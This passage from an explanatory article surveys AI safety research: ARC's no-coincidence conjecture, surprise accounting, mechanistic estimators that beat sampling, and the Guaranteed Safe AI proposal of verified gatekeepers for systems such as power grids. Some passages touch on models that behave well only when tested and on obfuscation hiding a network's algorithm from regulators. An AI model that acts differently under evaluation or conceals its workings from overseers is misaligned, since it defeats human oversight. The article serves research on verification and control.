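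ARC's suggested form allows at most about 10^70,000 designs for 60-bit circuits. At odds of 10^−455,000, that is far too few to expect even one to be special by chance. The reply therefore answers the simple version of the objection, but it doesn't prove the conjecture, because real circuits are not random shuffles and the explanation might be too long or too strange for any fast verifier to check.

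The evidence so far is limited. ARC first proved a similar statement about triangles in random networks of points and links. With three groups of 10,000 points and a 1 per cent chance of a link between any two points in different groups, we would expect about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. The theorem concerns networks with far more triangles, roughly 10 million or more, and gives a fast verifier that uses advice to detect their structure. ARC considers this setting too simple to be very informative. Its researchers also generated small special circuits and found that each had an obvious structure, but larger ones might not.

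Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the no-coincidence conjecture. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspect that, if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out a circuit that is special by pure luck. The researchers could still find a verifier that seems to work. *Amplifying the Computational No Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. In June 2026, ARC conceded that it did not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to explain behaviour, and said that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a serious warning sign.

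### An explanation that nobody can find

Even a proof of the conjecture would leave the practical problem of finding the advice, because the conjecture is only that the advice exists. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling a program, is possible. The Alignment Research Center accepts that it could, in principle, hide everything about a network's algorithm except its input-output behaviour from anyone with a realistic amount of computing power. The scrambled version would still have a short explanation, consisting of the original program and a record of how it was scrambled, but a reader who saw only the finished parameters could not feasibly recover that explanation.

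ARC therefore wants to watch a network during training and record each new structure as it forms. A map made this way would depend on the training records as well as the finished parameters, so a regulator who received only the finished model could not use it.

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes explanations that fall short of proof and scores them by how much surprise they remove. If a circuit answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, the chance of doing so by luck is 2⁻²⁰, so the result carries 20 bits of surprise. An explanation that contains 6 bits of surprise itself and leaves 2 bits unexplained lowers the total to 8. ARC doesn't require the explanations to make sense to people. It wants to use them in calculations, such as estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe.

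### Estimating behaviour without trusting samples

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) describes a more concrete goal of beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Its *matching sampling principle* holds that, for any architecture, some mechanistic method can estimate average behaviour at least as well as sampling can with the same effort. A mechanistic method never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

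ARC illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a function λ that is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. Suppose we want to estimate its average over the first 2³⁰ numbers. We check 1,000 of them and find 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic method might start from the assumption that the values are balanced and unrelated to one another, then correct only for the 1,000 checked values, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

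The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports an estimator for multilayer perceptrons that is more efficient than sampling on average over random parameters. The method's advantage for safety is that a model can't earn trust just by behaving well in a test. Trained parameters are not random, so the method would also need advice about their structure. Its starting assumptions could be wrong, and ARC's broader bet is that some findable structure would then explain why.

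ARC also tried to prove a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always keep the sum of its average squared errors finite. Sampling does not, because its average squared error after t samples is proportional to 1/t, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. An estimator would need to improve only slightly faster than this to make the sum finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report on 4 December 2026 that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, which they verified in Lean. They now consider the paper's main conjecture very likely false.

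The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle or the no-coincidence conjecture. But "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, and the stronger conjecture might have provided a substitute. AI systems could then have searched for estimators that beat sampling by the required margin, without anyone judging whether those estimators were mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues treat the result as a small setback for ARC's overall agenda and a larger one for the hope of finding a simple formal test.

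### Building only where analysis is possible

Engineers could also choose systems that they can analyse, instead of looking for a theory that covers every system. The proposals for "bubbles of legibility" apply this idea to parts of the world, and concept bottlenecks apply it to language models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general version with three components:

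- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI schedules power stations. It might propose a plan together with a proof that no cable will carry more than its safe load if demand stays within a forecast range. A small program can check the proof without information about how the AI found the plan. This avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem because the checker can reject any plan that comes without a valid proof. Much of the work of explaining networks also becomes unnecessary, since the AI can remain unreadable.

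The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, committed £59 million to this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme's stated aim was to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI that checks and limits what other AI systems do. Its proposed applications included energy networks.

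The main criticism is that a proof applies only to the world model, which may not match the world. For example, if thousands of households install batteries that all start charging at the same moment, demand may go outside the forecast range, and the proof no longer guarantees anything. Engineers can monitor the assumptions and switch to a cautious backup plan when one fails, which seems workable for a power grid. This is much harder for an AI that talks to people, because nobody has a mathematical model of how a conversation will affect someone, or a precise specification of which effects count as harm.

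If systems outside a narrower region are more useful, some developers will also build those. A guarantee about the scheduling AI won't protect the grid from an attack by someone else's agent. The approach is therefore most promising where an operator or regulator can refuse unproved actions, as a grid operator can for the equipment it controls.
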